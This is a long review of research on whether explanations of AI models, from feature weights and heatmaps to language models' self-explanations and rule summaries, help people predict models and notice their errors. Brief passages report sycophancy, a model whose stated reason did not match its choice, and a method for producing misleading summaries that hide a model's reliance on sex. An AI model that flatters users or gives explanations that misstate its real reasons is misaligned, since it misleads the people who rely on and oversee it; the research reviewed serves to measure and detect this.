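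In a second experiment, nine months later, 604 people looked up facts using a language model's answers. Those who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. The video seems to have made people more alert to a warning sign already in the text. Chen and colleagues note that people in earlier research were more sensitive to whether a model's answers were consistent than to whether they were correct. A wrong answer that is consistent lacks this warning sign, even for a reader who understands that a machine produced it.

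Lessons in AI literacy, which usually cover how the systems work and how to judge their output, have had mixed results in studies. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that such a lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. A 2025 preprint is titled *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. Both results could be true of the same lesson, since a student may ask better questions and still accept a wrong answer that looks right.

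Knowing why a language model makes an error helps most when the user is the cause. Language models tend to go along with what a user has already told them, even when it is wrong, which researchers call *sycophancy*. In the preliminary results of *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people who gave a model poorer initial rankings got poorer advice back. A lesson on AI literacy and prompting significantly improved the advice, because the models copied users' incorrect rankings less often. A user who knows about this tendency can ask for the model's ranking before giving her own, much as EluciDebug's users could change a word's importance. But even after the lesson, errors in the conversation still spread into the advice, and the researchers doubt that prompting and AI literacy are enough without changes to the systems.

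## Do explanations of single answers help people predict the model?

Explanations in AI products and experiments usually cover one answer at a time, unlike a lesson on how the whole system works. A user who reads enough of these local explanations might work out what the model responds to and predict what it will do with a new case. Researchers have tested this with forward and counterfactual simulation, and sometimes by asking people directly whether the model will be right.

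### What the explanations look like

Hase and Bansal used short film reviews, which a neural network classed as positive or negative. It classed "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. Most of the explanations that researchers have tested take one of five forms:

- *Feature weights* list the parts of the input that counted most, with a number for each. LIME finds these numbers by making many small changes to the input, recording the model's outputs, and fitting a simple weighted sum to them. For this review, "funny" and "moment" had positive weights and "sucks" had a weight of −0.23.
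- *Highlights* give similar information as colour on the words of a text or the regions of an image. On an image, they are often called a heatmap.
- *Rules* state a condition under which the model nearly always gives the same answer, for example that a review contains the word "bittersweet". Hase and Bansal used a method called Anchor to find them.
- *Similar examples* show another case that the model treats as alike. For this review, it was one that called a different film not great but "a perfectly acceptable widget".
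- *Counterfactual explanations* show a slightly changed input that would get a different answer.

### Predicting a model of films and incomes

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates, all of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some worked with the film-review network, which classified about 81% of new reviews correctly. Others worked with a network that used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and was right about 83% of the time.

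Before seeing explanations, the students correctly predicted the network's answer on 63% of the film reviews and 71% of the income records, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The table shows how many percentage points they gained with explanations. The first two columns and the last two divide the same responses in different ways.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
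|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weights (LIME) | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Rules (Anchor) | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Similar example | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Steps to the opposite answer | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four together | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two gains in bold were statistically significant, and both are uncertain. The 95% interval runs from about 2 to 20 points for LIME and from 1 to 18 for similar examples. The table contains 20 comparisons, so one of them would probably look significant by luck even if no explanation helped. A strict correction for the ten comparisons in each half would require a *p*-value below 0.005, but the two results have *p*-values of 0.014 and 0.032. However, some combinations of method and data had only three students, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of five points.

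LIME may have helped more with income records because every record has the same columns. A student who learns how much education counted in the prediction for one person can use that for the next. Most words in a film review don't recur in other reviews. In the forward test, students studied 16 explained reviews, and LIME listed five words for each, so they could learn the weights of at most 80 words.

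Other explanations failed because they covered only the original input. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Hase and Bansal then changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", and the network switched to negative. After seeing explanations of the first answer, students predicted the switch in only 7 of 13 responses.

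LIME had given each of its five words a weight below 0.04, on top of a baseline of 0.91, so losing the three changed words would subtract at most 0.12 and leave the review clearly positive. The weights gave no information about "devoid", which was not in the original. The rule was that the network almost always answers "positive" when "bittersweet" is present, but students couldn't infer from this what happens when the word is gone. To predict the switch, they needed to know what the answer depended on, and the explanations showed only what had been enough to produce it.

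### Predicting when a model will be wrong

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, asked some people to predict when a model would fail and others to predict its exact answers. The model answered questions about photographs by choosing from 1,000 possible answers, and its answers followed some strange patterns. When asked the colour of a small object, it might name the main colour of the whole picture. It usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?", whatever the picture showed.

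The researchers hired 280 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker considered a single question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 different images. After each of the first 50 images, some workers learned what the model had done. The researchers scored the workers on the last 50 images, for which nobody received feedback.

| | Will the model be right? | What exactly will it answer? |
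|---|---|---|
| Best simple guess | 58.3% (always "yes") | 31.4% (its usual answer to that question) |
| People without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| People with feedback | 75.8% | 51.1% |

Over fifty rounds of feedback, people learned a lot about where this model failed. For example, those given the question "What time is it?" learned that the model answered with phrases like "daytime" rather than clock times.

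Other workers also saw one of three explanations: a chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers (without the answers themselves), a map of the words and image regions it had attended to, or a heatmap from a method called Grad-CAM. None of the explanations made a statistically significant difference, whether or not people also received feedback. The researchers spread the workers over many conditions, so the study could have missed a small benefit. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

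They also trained programs to predict the model's failures, which gives some idea of how much people could have learned from the explanations. A program that used only the model's confidence in its top answer was right 60% of the time, barely better than always answering "yes", so workers had little to learn from the confidence chart. A program that used the question and the heatmap was right 73% of the time, so the heatmaps contained useful information. However, that program was trained on most of a large dataset, while the workers had only 50 images.

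### Simulating a model and noticing its mistakes

People who can predict a model's answers well may still miss its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues measured both abilities in the same people. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model used either two of these facts or all eight, and people saw either its formula or only its predicted price. The two-feature formula was

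price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

This explanation is about as complete as one can be, because a reader can work out exactly how much each bathroom added to a price. The eight-feature model was about as accurate. The researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price, except for one near the end.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and saw what each had sold for. For each of 12 more apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate, without learning the sale price. The first ten of these 12 were ordinary. The eleventh had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the model predicted $1.19 million, although the apartment had sold for $649,000. The researchers invented the twelfth, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model predicted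 about $1.5 million, of which $700,000 was for the second and third bathrooms.

People who could see the two-feature formula were much better at predicting the model's prices than everyone else. But on the ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its formula hidden. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than they were. On the invented apartment, people who could see a formula corrected the model's price less than people who could not.

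The table gives the approximate size of these effects in standard deviations, calculated from the researchers' test statistics. The first column compares people who saw the two-feature formula with the other three groups. The second compares everyone who saw a formula with everyone who didn't.

| Experiment | Advantage in predicting the model | Shortfall in correcting the invented apartment's price |
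|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| 2: prices cut to a tenth | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| 3: people made their own estimates first | not measured | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 4: no warning | not measured | 0.37 |
| 4: warning about the unusual layout | not measured | 0.00 |

Seeing the formula therefore made people much better at predicting the model's prices and slightly worse at noticing a large mistake. The evidence from the eleventh apartment is less clear, because people who could see a formula priced it less accurately in the first two experiments but did not stay significantly closer to the model's price.

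The researchers think the main cause was too much information. A person reading coefficients may not notice that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms. In the third experiment, people had already priced every apartment before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, a message told half of the participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those participants moved further from the model's price, and seeing the formula no longer made a difference. Such a message requires a way to detect unusual cases, and the researchers suggest training a second model to do this.

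They offer a second explanation for the first two experiments, in which people gave their final estimate while their guess of the model's price was still on the screen. People who couldn't see the formula wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed too low. Those guesses may have pulled their final estimates in the right direction, in which case a less accurate mental model led to a better decision. But the difference also appeared in the fourth experiment, where people made no such guess, so this can't be the whole explanation.

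People who saw the most detail, all eight weights, did worst of the four groups at predicting the model, following it and estimating prices, although the researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance.

The researchers could tell from the formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms in a small home, and they used this to choose their unusual apartments. Participants saw the same formula, but they were busy estimating prices and nothing prompted them to ask where it would go wrong. Most EluciDebug users missed the effect of folder sizes in the same way.

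### When a heatmap shows a shortcut

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found that the same explanations can be very useful for one task and useless for another. They recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and kept about 240 for each of three tasks after removing those who failed their checks. In each task, people saw three batches of five images with the model's answers. After each batch, they predicted the model's answers to seven new images, shown without explanations. They could look back at the earlier examples while doing so.

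- *Husky or wolf?* The researchers trained a network on biased images, so it judged by the background, such as snow or grass, and not by the animal. It was wrong about half of the images in the study.
- *Which family does this leaf belong to?* The two plant families have leaves of similar shape, so a layperson had to find out what else the network was using.
- *Kit fox or red fox?* A standard image classifier often confused these animals, and it was wrong about half of the images shown.

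Each person saw one of six kinds of heatmap, no heatmap, or a control heatmap made without using the model. The table gives results for some of these groups, as the share of the network's answers that people predicted correctly, averaged over the three tests. Results in bold are significantly better than those with no heatmap.

| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
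| Control | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | **82%** | 83% | 54% |
| SmoothGrad | **74%** | **85%** | 56% |
| Saliency | 66% | **85%** | 60% |

Grad-CAM improved predictions on the husky task by about 20 points, much more than any explanation did in Hase and Bansal's study. People saw 15 heatmaps and didn't have them while predicting, so they must have learned a rule. Grad-CAM marks a coarse patch of the image, which may be enough to show that the network uses the snow. Saliency marks individual pixels, which may be better for showing that a network uses the veins or edge of a leaf.

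None of the heatmaps helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which part of an image the network relies on, but not which features of that part matter. On a husky picture, location is enough because snow looks nothing like grass. But if the heatmap marks a fox's ears, the user still doesn't know whether the network is responding to their shape, size or colour. They tested this explanation by measuring how similar the highlighted regions of the two categories looked. Heatmaps helped less when the regions were more similar, and similarity was high for the foxes with every method. This is a correlation across three tasks, so it supports their explanation but doesn't prove it.

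Developers usually choose between such methods with an automatic test that removes the pixels a heatmap ranks highest and measures how far the model's score drops. Methods that did well on this test were no more useful to people in the study, and possibly slightly less useful. A heatmap can accurately show which pixels matter without teaching a user anything about the model.

### Whether the user knows the subject

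The explanations in these studies could also have helped some people more than others. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared a subject that people feel they know something about with one they don't. In one experiment, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 predicted whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area. Each person judged 32 cases, first alone and then again after seeing a model's prediction.

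The researchers compared four kinds of explanation with a control group that had none. *Feature importance* shows how much each feature matters to the model, and *feature contribution* shows how far each feature pushed a particular prediction up or down. The other two were similar cases and counterfactual explanations. The researchers asked whether each kind helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it more when it was right than when it was wrong.

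In the forest task, many of the explanations did none of these things. In the reoffending task, where people felt more knowledgeable, feature contribution explanations did the most. Even there, counterfactual explanations did not seem to improve people's trust in this way, although they are supposed to resemble how people explain decisions to one another.

The difference probably arises because users need some idea of what should matter before they can judge an explanation. If a chart shows that a defendant's age raised the prediction, most people have a view on whether that makes sense. Few have a view on how much an area's elevation should count towards a prediction of spruce. But those views can be wrong. In the same researchers' loan experiment, people trusted the model more when its explanations matched their beliefs, although it was no more accurate.

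### Why an explanation may not reveal an error

An explanation of one answer shows which features produced it, even when the answer is wrong. Suppose the readmission classifier recommends the follow-up programme for a 75-year-old with high blood pressure. The explanation lists two points for age and one for blood pressure, whether or not the patient is later readmitted.

An explanation can help a user spot errors only if it tends to look different when the model is wrong. By Bayes' rule,

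odds of an error after seeing the explanation = odds before × (share of wrong answers with such an explanation ÷ share of right answers with such an explanation).

Suppose a program that detects fake hotel reviews is right 90% of the time, and it highlights general words of praise in 60% of its wrong verdicts and 20% of its right ones. Seeing such a highlight triples the odds of an error from 1:9 to 3:9, which raises the chance of an error from 10% to 25%. The verdict is still probably right, so the user should accept it unless she has other reasons for doubt. To make an error more likely than not, the highlight would have to be more than nine times as common among wrong verdicts as among right ones. With a program that is right 99% of the time, it would have to be more than 99 times as common. The models in these experiments all predate today's large language models, and several were wrong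 on about half of the test cases, which makes errors much easier to find than they would be with an accurate system.

The user also has to know the ratio, which the explanation doesn't contain. She might expect a fake review to contain praise and become more confident when she sees it highlighted.

Experiments on whether people can spot errors are consistent with this. Carton, Mei and Resnick state their result in the title of *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), people could tell to some extent whether an AI was right, presumably by judging the cases themselves, and adding an explanation did not significantly change this. Fok and Weld list many similar experiments, on subjects from stock prices to pretrial detention. Most of the explanations in those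 experiments were feature weights or highlighted words, which don't let a user check a forecast.

A user could still combine several explanations to work out the model's rule, and then where the rule goes wrong. For a very simple model, this takes only a few well-chosen cases. The explanation for the 75-year-old shows that age and blood pressure add up to three points and a recommendation. Another, for a younger patient, shows one point for living alone, one for being in hospital last spring, and no recommendation. A doctor who knows that the classifier uses only four risk factors can now write down its whole rule.

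An image network or a text classifier has no short list of factors, and each explanation covers only one input and others very close to it. The user has to decide which features of one explanation will matter in the next case, remember them, and notice when two explanations conflict. This can go wrong, as it did for the researchers who saw imaginary patterns in their own heatmaps. Products also rarely select which cases to explain, so a user may read 50 explanations of easy cases and none from the group where the model fails.

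The apartment experiments suggest that explanations also take attention away from the case. This may be why the fluent French speakers did worse when they could read a transcription.

### The best case for explanations

Explanations helped most when they exposed a visible shortcut. Someone who learns that a network labels any animal on snow a wolf can predict its answers, and if she can recognise a husky, she also knows which answers will be wrong. She learns this rule from several heatmaps together. A single heatmap highlighting the snow doesn't show that an answer is wrong, because the network relies on the background for its right answers too. The rule is short and depends only on things she can see. A shortcut based on something less visible, such as a faint pattern left by a particular camera, would be much harder to learn this way.

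*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* tested three kinds of explanation on people who had to decide, with an AI's advice, whether to pick a mushroom. Showing people similar examples improved their decisions most overall, but the effects varied from one mushroom to another. All three kinds seemed especially effective when they revealed a reason to doubt the AI's classification.

When an AI shows similar examples with its answer, people can compare mushrooms by eye. If the AI calls a mushroom edible but the examples look nothing like it, the user has evidence about both the mushroom and the AI, even if she knows nothing about the AI's other errors. This works less well when the user can't judge the resemblance, as with two defendants' records.

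Explanations may also help when users learn the outcomes, because outcomes can teach them which explanations tend to accompany errors. Berger and colleagues interpreted their re-analysis this way, although none of the studies in it varied feedback experimentally. Chandrasekaran and colleagues did vary it, and found no significant benefit from adding explanations to feedback. The two results may not conflict, since the first concerns team performance and the second concerns people's predictions of a model. Feedback also can't make an explanation useful if the explanation looks the same for right and wrong answers, and the confidence chart looked nearly the same for both.

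Developers can check this before they show explanations to users by training a simple program to predict the model's errors from the explanations, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues did. If the program does no better than always predicting that the model is right, users are unlikely to learn much from the explanations alone. The program should get the input as well as the explanation, or it would miss cases like the husky, where the user supplies knowledge that the explanation lacks. A good result shows that the information is there, but not that people can use it. The program that used heatmaps reached 73%, but workers who saw the same kind of heatmap gained nothing from it.

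## Do a language model's explanations of itself make it predictable?

A language model can explain its answers in words, and a single sentence, unlike a heatmap, can cover many cases. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If she knows that penguins can't fly, she will expect an error there. But if the model answers "no" for penguins, its explanation has given her a false idea of how it behaves.

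### From an explanation to a prediction

*Do Models Explain Themselves?*, the 2023 paper that this example comes from, turned the idea into a test with four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models write up to ten related questions that the explanation seems to settle.
3. A person reads the original question, the answer and the explanation, and decides what answer they imply to each related question. If they imply none, the researchers drop the question.
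4. The model answers the remaining questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the ones the person inferred.

Precision is the share of the inferred answers that match the model's. The researchers also scored how varied the remaining questions were:

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

If a reader expects from a model's explanation that it will answer "yes" to related questions about penguins, ostriches, sparrows and robins, but it says "yes" only for sparrows and robins, the explanation has a precision of 50% because half of the reader's predictions were right. The explanation "Humans do not consume meat" has higher generality than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it lets the reader predict the model's answers to a wider range of questions.

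The tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Precision was similar whether a model wrote out its reasoning before answering or justified its answer afterwards. In one failure, GPT-4 said a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, then said pork belly would not be hard to find.

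People also rated how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and coherent. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.01), although different people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.39. Convincing explanations were therefore no more useful than unconvincing ones for predicting the model's other answers. The researchers concluded that training models to produce explanations people approve of might not make the models easier to predict.

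A precision of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would predict the answers with no explanation. The two models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. If they did as well on the related questions, a reader who knew the facts and assumed the model did too would be right about 76% of the time without an explanation. *ALMANACS* (2023) did include a comparison without explanations, using a language model as the reader. On average, none of its four explanation methods improved the reader's predictions about two small language models.

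### Explanations of longer answers

A reader can predict some of a summary's contents, but not its exact wording. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) split each explanation into pieces, such as "include the key event" and "include quotes". For each new article that contained all of these elements, they checked how many also appeared in the model's summary.

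With human judges, GPT-4 Turbo's precision was 81% to 89% for news summaries but only 51% to 59% for medical suggestions. A larger automatic test that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a similar gap. A small change in a medical question can rightly change the advice. Someone who has chest pain during exercise might be told to warm up properly, but if he mentions that he has just started taking a caffeine supplement, he might be told to stop taking it.

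The high score for summaries doesn't show that the explanations helped, because most readers would expect a news summary to include the key event anyway. The low medical score may be partly due to measurement error, since GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly.

### What the explanation adds

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanations help a reader predict its answers. They studied 18 models, including leading ones from early 2026, using 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In the heart disease data, for example, a model says whether a patient has the disease and explains why. Another language model, acting as the reader, predicts the first model's answer for a second patient whose record differs in at most two features. The reader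 always sees the answer about the first patient, and predicts once without the explanation and once with it.

The researchers averaged the results over five reader models and calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanations achieved:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

| Model that explained itself | Readers' accuracy without explanation | Readers' accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Cases where all five readers were wrong despite the explanation |
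|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |

Explanations improved predictions of all 18 models' behavior, by 4 to 11 percentage points. Very small models explained themselves worst, but size made no clear difference among the leading models. The gain was 43% on diabetes and 6% on the moral dilemmas, where some small models' explanations made predictions worse.

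An explanation might help only because it gives the reader more to think about. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain dropped from 35.9% to 31.7% in the GPT-5 family and by 1.7 to 3.0 points in the other four. A model's own explanation was better in all five families, but another model's explanation achieved roughly nine tenths of the gain. The difference is about one extra correct prediction in every hundred.

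Part of the reason may be that readers tended to predict changes that didn't happen. When the tested model gave both patients the same answer, readers predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and 12% to 20% with it. Always predicting no change would avoid this mistake, so that simple rule would be another useful baseline.

Many newer models also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. For the Qwen 3 models, whose full reasoning Mayne and colleagues could read, the short explanation written for the user helped readers more than the reasoning did. The reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanation 135, so the relevant part of the reasoning may have been harder to find. Longer reasoning slightly improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations but not GPT-5.2's.

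Developers can train a model to write reasoning that makes its answers easier to predict, but the gain on ordinary related questions has been small. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model when its reasoning helped a reader predict its answer to a related question. They kept only questions on which the model and the reader disagreed about the correct answer, so the reader could not succeed by assuming the model agreed with it. Training raised the reader's accuracy by about two points.

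### What people gain

Mayne and colleagues used only language models as readers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. When they saw its explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

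Explanations helped people most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. Some explanations misled people who had first guessed correctly. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

When two language models took the same kind of test, their accuracy rose with explanations by about 15 points for the stronger one and 31 for the weaker. These gains are not quite comparable with people's, because the models could decline to guess. Without explanations, the weaker model scored 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions, which is below chance and suggests that declining counted as a mistake. Some of its gain may therefore come from guessing more often. The people in this experiment were predicting GPT-4, an old model, so it is still unclear how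 much people would gain from the explanations of current models.

### When a model stands in for the reader

Researchers use language models in place of human readers because human studies are slow and expensive. *ConSim* (2025) uses them to test explanations of text classifiers and treats the results as an approximation that can show where a human study would be worthwhile.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), GPT-4 agreed with people about what an explanation implied almost as often as people agreed with one another. But the models that read explanations in Hong and Roth's study matched people's predictions only about 60% of the time. The difference may come from the tasks. The first study required everyone to infer only what the explanation logically implied, whereas Hong and Roth's participants could guess however they liked, which is more like what people do when they use an AI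 at work.

A model may also predict another model well because the two make similar mistakes. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers on test sets where the classifier was wrong half the time. A model that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Yet models that had seen only the names of the categories, with no examples or explanations, scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors. The classifier and the models may have misjudged the same ambiguous texts.

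Explanations then changed the readers' predictions very little, even when one explanation was much better than another. In a task of telling dentists from physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". The average score was 71.2% with either method.

Hiding the category names stops readers from solving the task directly, but an explanation can then help them just by identifying the categories. Poché and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "Class 0" and added a dummy explanation that only revealed which category each label stood for. This dummy beat every real method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

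Using several reader models partly solves the problem. Mayne and colleagues used five and, when they swapped explanations, excluded readers from the same family as the model that wrote the explanations. But models from different developers can still be alike. In Poché and colleagues' tests, readers from three developers made the same prediction about 85% of the time.

### Good predictions from the wrong reason

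An explanation can also help a reader predict a model without giving the real cause of its answers. Suppose a language model recommends a follow-up programme to every patient over 70 and to no one else, but always cites the patient's blood pressure as the reason. Half of the patients are over 70, and 80% of those have high blood pressure, compared with 20% of the younger patients. A doctor who believes the explanation will predict the model's recommendation correctly for 80% of her patients, compared with 50% if she guessed. She will be wrong about every younger patient with high blood pressure and every older patient without it.

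A test can expose the false explanation by using cases where age and high blood pressure don't go together. Mayne and colleagues' pairs of records, which differ in only one or two features, do this to some extent. The false explanation is still useful to the doctor as long as her patients stay the same. If she moves to a clinic where many younger patients have high blood pressure, her predictions will get worse, and she won't be able to tell from the explanations that this has happened.

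Mayne and colleagues found a clear case of a model not following its stated reason. GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although all five readers of its explanation had predicted it would continue. Across the models, all five readers were wrong in roughly 6% to 15% of cases. That figure overstates how often explanations mislead, because it includes cases the readers would also have got wrong without an explanation.

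A model's own explanation helps readers predict its answers better than another model's explanation does, which is some evidence that it reflects the real cause of those answers. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised how recently she had joined, while Claude's emphasised her low pay, junior post, age and education. The two models gave different answers for a similar employee with longer service and more education. All five readers predicted these answers correctly from each model's own explanation, and incorrectly after the researchers swapped the explanations.

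A more direct test is to ask a model which change to the input would reverse its decision, then make that change and see whether the decision reverses. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at naming such changes. When models were prompted to work from a written rationale, they proposed smaller changes that were closer to the reasons people would give, but those changes reversed the decision less often. As with the plausibility ratings from 2023, explanations that looked better to people did not predict the model's behavior any better.

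## Do summaries of a whole model work better than explanations of single cases?

An explanation of a single answer leaves the user to infer how the model treats other cases. A global explanation is meant to describe how the model behaves across all cases. Some are sets of rules, and others are small collections of cases chosen to represent the rest.

### Writing a model down as rules

In 2016, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec proposed *interpretable decision sets*, which consist of separate if-then rules. A reader can apply each rule without knowing the others, which isn't true of a decision tree or a list of "else if" conditions. Take the readmission classifier that gives two points for being over 70 and one each for high blood pressure, living alone and an earlier admission, and recommends the follow-up programme at three points. As a decision set, it looks like this:

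- Over 70 with high blood pressure: recommend.
- Over 70 and living alone: recommend.
- Over 70 with an earlier admission: recommend.
- High blood pressure, living alone and an earlier admission: recommend.
- Anyone else: do not recommend.

If a developer uses a decision set as the model itself, the description is exact. But Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) point out in *Anchors* that almost no rule-based system suits text or images, which have far too many features, and that such systems are not accurate enough in some other fields.

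The alternative is to keep the complex model and fit a simple one that imitates it. The developer runs the complex model on many cases, records its answers, and trains a short tree or set of rules to reproduce those answers instead of the true outcomes. The usual measure of success is

fidelity = cases where the summary and the model give the same answer ÷ all cases.

Suppose each of the four risk factors is present in half of the patients, independently of the others. Then all 16 combinations of risk factors are equally common, and the classifier recommends the programme for 8 of them.

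| Summary: the classifier recommends the programme to | Rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Patients over 70 | 1 | 87.5% |
| Patients over 70, and patients with all three other risk factors | 2 | 93.75% |
| Patients who fit any of the four rules above | 4 | 100% |

The one-rule summary is the easiest to remember, but it is wrong about patients over 70 with no other risk factor and younger patients with all three others. A reader can't tell from the summary which patients it gets wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues make this objection to imitation models in general, arguing that they lead users to wrong conclusions, especially because it is unclear where the imitation is faithful. In Kulesza and colleagues' music study, most of the participants who read a single tree that imitated 100 others ranked near the bottom on understanding.

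### Summaries for subgroups

MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations), which Lakkaraju and colleagues published in 2019, divides the cases into subgroups and writes a few rules for each. *How do I fool you?* (2019) describes its output as if-then statements nested two deep. The outer condition picks out a subgroup, and the inner rules describe what the model does there. The method searches for the set of rules that best combines fidelity with seven measures of how easy the rules are to read, such as how few there are. For the readmission classifier, it might produce:

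- *If the patient is over 70:* recommend if there is any other risk factor.
- *If the patient is 70 or younger:* recommend if there are all three others.

This is exact, and a doctor who sees only elderly patients needs only the first line. Real models are harder to summarize. *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (2020), which introduces a rival method, reports a fidelity for MUSE of 83% to 88% on three sets of tabular records and 72% to 75% on three sets of texts. MUSE's rules therefore disagreed with the neural network on about 25% to 28% of the texts.

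*Incremental XAI* (2024) argues that methods like MUSE describe each subgroup faithfully but don't account for users having to remember the descriptions and relate them to one another. The rules for different subgroups may use different features. The paper proposes explaining the largest subgroup first and describing the others by how they differ from it.

A summary can match a model's answers, and so have high fidelity, without giving the model's reasons. *How do I fool you?* adapts MUSE to produce high-fidelity summaries that leave out features the developer wants to hide. For example, a lender whose model relied on applicants' sex could publish a summary that mentioned only correlated features, such as type of job.

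Fidelity is also a poor measure of how well a summary reveals an AI's errors. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of cases. A list of the correct answers would have a fidelity of 95%, higher than MUSE reached on any of those six datasets, but would not reveal any errors. An imitation model may do nearly the same, because a short set of rules leaves out odd exceptions, some of which are mistakes.

### Choosing which cases to explain

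A developer can also summarise a model with a handful of local explanations if she chooses the cases well. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME and a method for choosing these cases, called *submodular pick*. The method rates a feature as more important if it has large weights in the explanations of many cases. The score of a set of cases is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of its explanations. The method builds the set one case at a time, always adding the case that raises the score most.

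Suppose being over 70 has an importance of 3, high blood pressure 2, and living alone and a hospital stay last spring 1 each. The method first picks a patient over 70 with high blood pressure, for a score of 5. Another patient like that would add nothing, and one over 70 who lives alone would add 1. A younger patient who lives alone and was in hospital last spring would add 2, so the method picks her explanation next, and the two explanations together cover all four features.

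This method avoids showing a user 50 explanations of similar easy cases. She still has to infer the rule from the examples, and the method doesn't prioritize cases that the model gets wrong.

### Rules that include their own limits

A user can also apply a local explanation too widely. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a text classifier rated "This movie is not bad" as positive, and LIME gave the word "not" a positive weight. A user might expect "not" to count as positive in other reviews too, but it doesn't in a review containing "not good".

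Their Anchors method explains a single answer with a rule that also shows which other cases it covers. A rule *A* is an *anchor* for case *x* if it holds for *x* and

P(model's answer to *z* = model's answer to *x* | *A* holds for *z*) ≥ 0.95.

Here *z* is a random variation on *x*. For texts, the method makes variations by replacing some words with similar ones. If several rules pass, it picks the one with the highest *coverage*, the share of variations the rule applies to.

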